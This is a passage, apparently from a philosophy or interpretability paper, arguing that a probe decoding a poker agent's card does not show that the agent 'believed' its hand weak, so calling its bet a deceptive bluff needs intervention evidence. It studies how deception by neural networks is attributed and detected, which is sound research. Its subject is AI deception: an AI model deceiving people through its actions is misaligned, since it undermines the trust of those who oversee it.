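A report that an agent bet although it "knew its hand was weak" may mean only that a probe could read the card from the network, which would also be true of the misread jack. It could also mean that the state guiding the bet encoded the hand as weak. That amounts to calling the bet a bluff, and a probe alone can't support that claim.

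Talking about knowledge instead of belief doesn't avoid the problem. Philosophers usually hold that knowledge requires belief, but Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, suggests that it doesn't. If he is right, one might say the misreading policy knew it held a jack without believing it. Its bet still wouldn't be a bluff, because the policy misread the card as a king and bet on that basis.

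The definition of belief matters most when a report accuses a network of deception. Herrmann and Levinstein want to measure belief partly in order to detect deception. Counting everything decodable as belief will make honest mistakes look like deception, but someone who follows Stich may conclude that no current poker network deceives anyone. It would be more useful to report where the probe found the jack, that replacing it with a king raised the probability of betting from 1/3 to 1, and in which hands the experimenter tried this.
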